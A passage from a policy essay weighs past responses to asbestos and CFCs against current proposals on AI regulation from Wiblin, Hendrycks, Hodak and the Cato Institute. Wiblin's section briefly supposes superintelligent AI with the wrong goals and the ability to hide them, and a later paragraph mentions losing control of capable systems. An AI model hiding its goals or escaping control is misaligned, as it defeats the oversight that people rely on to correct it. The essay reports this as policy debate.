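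Governments responded much faster to CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs would destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987, 13 years after the hypothesis, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. They first promised to halve the use of CFCs, then agreed in later amendments to phase them out. Even so, scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to return to its 1980 level only around 2066.

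Warnings about asbestos came before warnings about CFCs, so their timing can't explain why action on CFCs came so much sooner. Asbestos mainly harmed factory and building workers, who often fell ill decades after breathing in the dust. A damaged ozone layer threatened everyone, and satellites could map it. A few large companies made most CFCs, and they expected to sell substitutes. AI also has few frontier developers, but unlike the CFC makers, they have no harmless substitute to sell, and each expects to lose business if it stops alone.

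The agency chose its list from warnings that had turned out to be right, which creates a serious selection problem. We can't use the list to estimate what share of early warnings are right, or how often discussion leads to timely action. It will also leave out dangers that people prevented so early that hardly anyone remembers them.

In the agency's second volume, from 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and judged that only four really were. In many of the others, the danger was real or scientists were still arguing about it. This weakens the claim that regulators constantly overreact, but critics had chosen the cases, so they can't be used to estimate the missing rate either. Asbestos and CFCs support a more limited conclusion. Asbestos shows that long discussion doesn't guarantee timely action, and CFCs show that late action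 isn't inevitable.

### Nearly too late, or no emergency

Rob Wiblin thinks there is very little time left to act on AI. He thinks companies may fully automate AI research as soon as 2027. He wants people to slow the race while models are still around the human level, so that developers can test them and check their work. If they don't, he thinks companies will more likely than not build superintelligent machines with the wrong goals and the ability to hide them. He thinks the new Congress may sit during the two most important years for AI.

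He doubts that Congress will do enough. An AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which he thinks is possible. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. By his count, the Democrats have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so even if all of them agreed, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. In the meantime, he wants Congress to question AI companies under oath and to add funding for the likely federal AI regulator to bills that Trump would find hard to veto.

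Wiblin expects that stronger rules will require another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face break-in. Politicians might then become 10 or 100 times more willing to act, but many would know little about AI and would be under pressure to do something simple. For this reason, and because he thinks it is nearly too late, he wants people to draft good legislation now, while they still have time to think.

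Similar reasoning led Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, to a harsher remedy. In *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), he says he used to favour narrow technical rules, but companies blocked them for years. He now wants an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. Under his proposal, companies could keep selling access to their existing models and use the time to make them more reliable. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied on the same panel that enforcing such a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

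That objection is weaker for the data centres where frontier developers now train their models than for small computers, because a government can find data centres without watching everyone. It would become more serious if better methods let people train dangerous models on much less equipment. Hodak also thinks today's models already count as AGI. If so, AGI has arrived without the catastrophe some people expected, though most of them meant something more capable by the term.

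The Cato Institute sees no emergency. It finds that AI didn't seriously disrupt the American elections of 2024 or 2026, even though the World Economic Forum had ranked AI-driven misinformation as the world's greatest short-term threat in 2024. It thinks voters are good at judging what they read, and that labels and notes that add context can help them without the government deciding what is true. It worries more that broad rules will hold back useful inventions, and that one state's law on AI models could in effect bind the whole country. It would consider narrower laws, such as those on privacy or autonomous weapons.

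Two quiet elections are good evidence about misinformation but little evidence about whether developers could lose control of a much more capable system. Still, the Cato Institute can fairly ask people who predict disaster to account for the predictions that failed. Like Wiblin, it also expects the White House to resist a strong federal AI law. Wiblin wants California to pass a stopgap law immediately, which is the kind of state law the institute fears.
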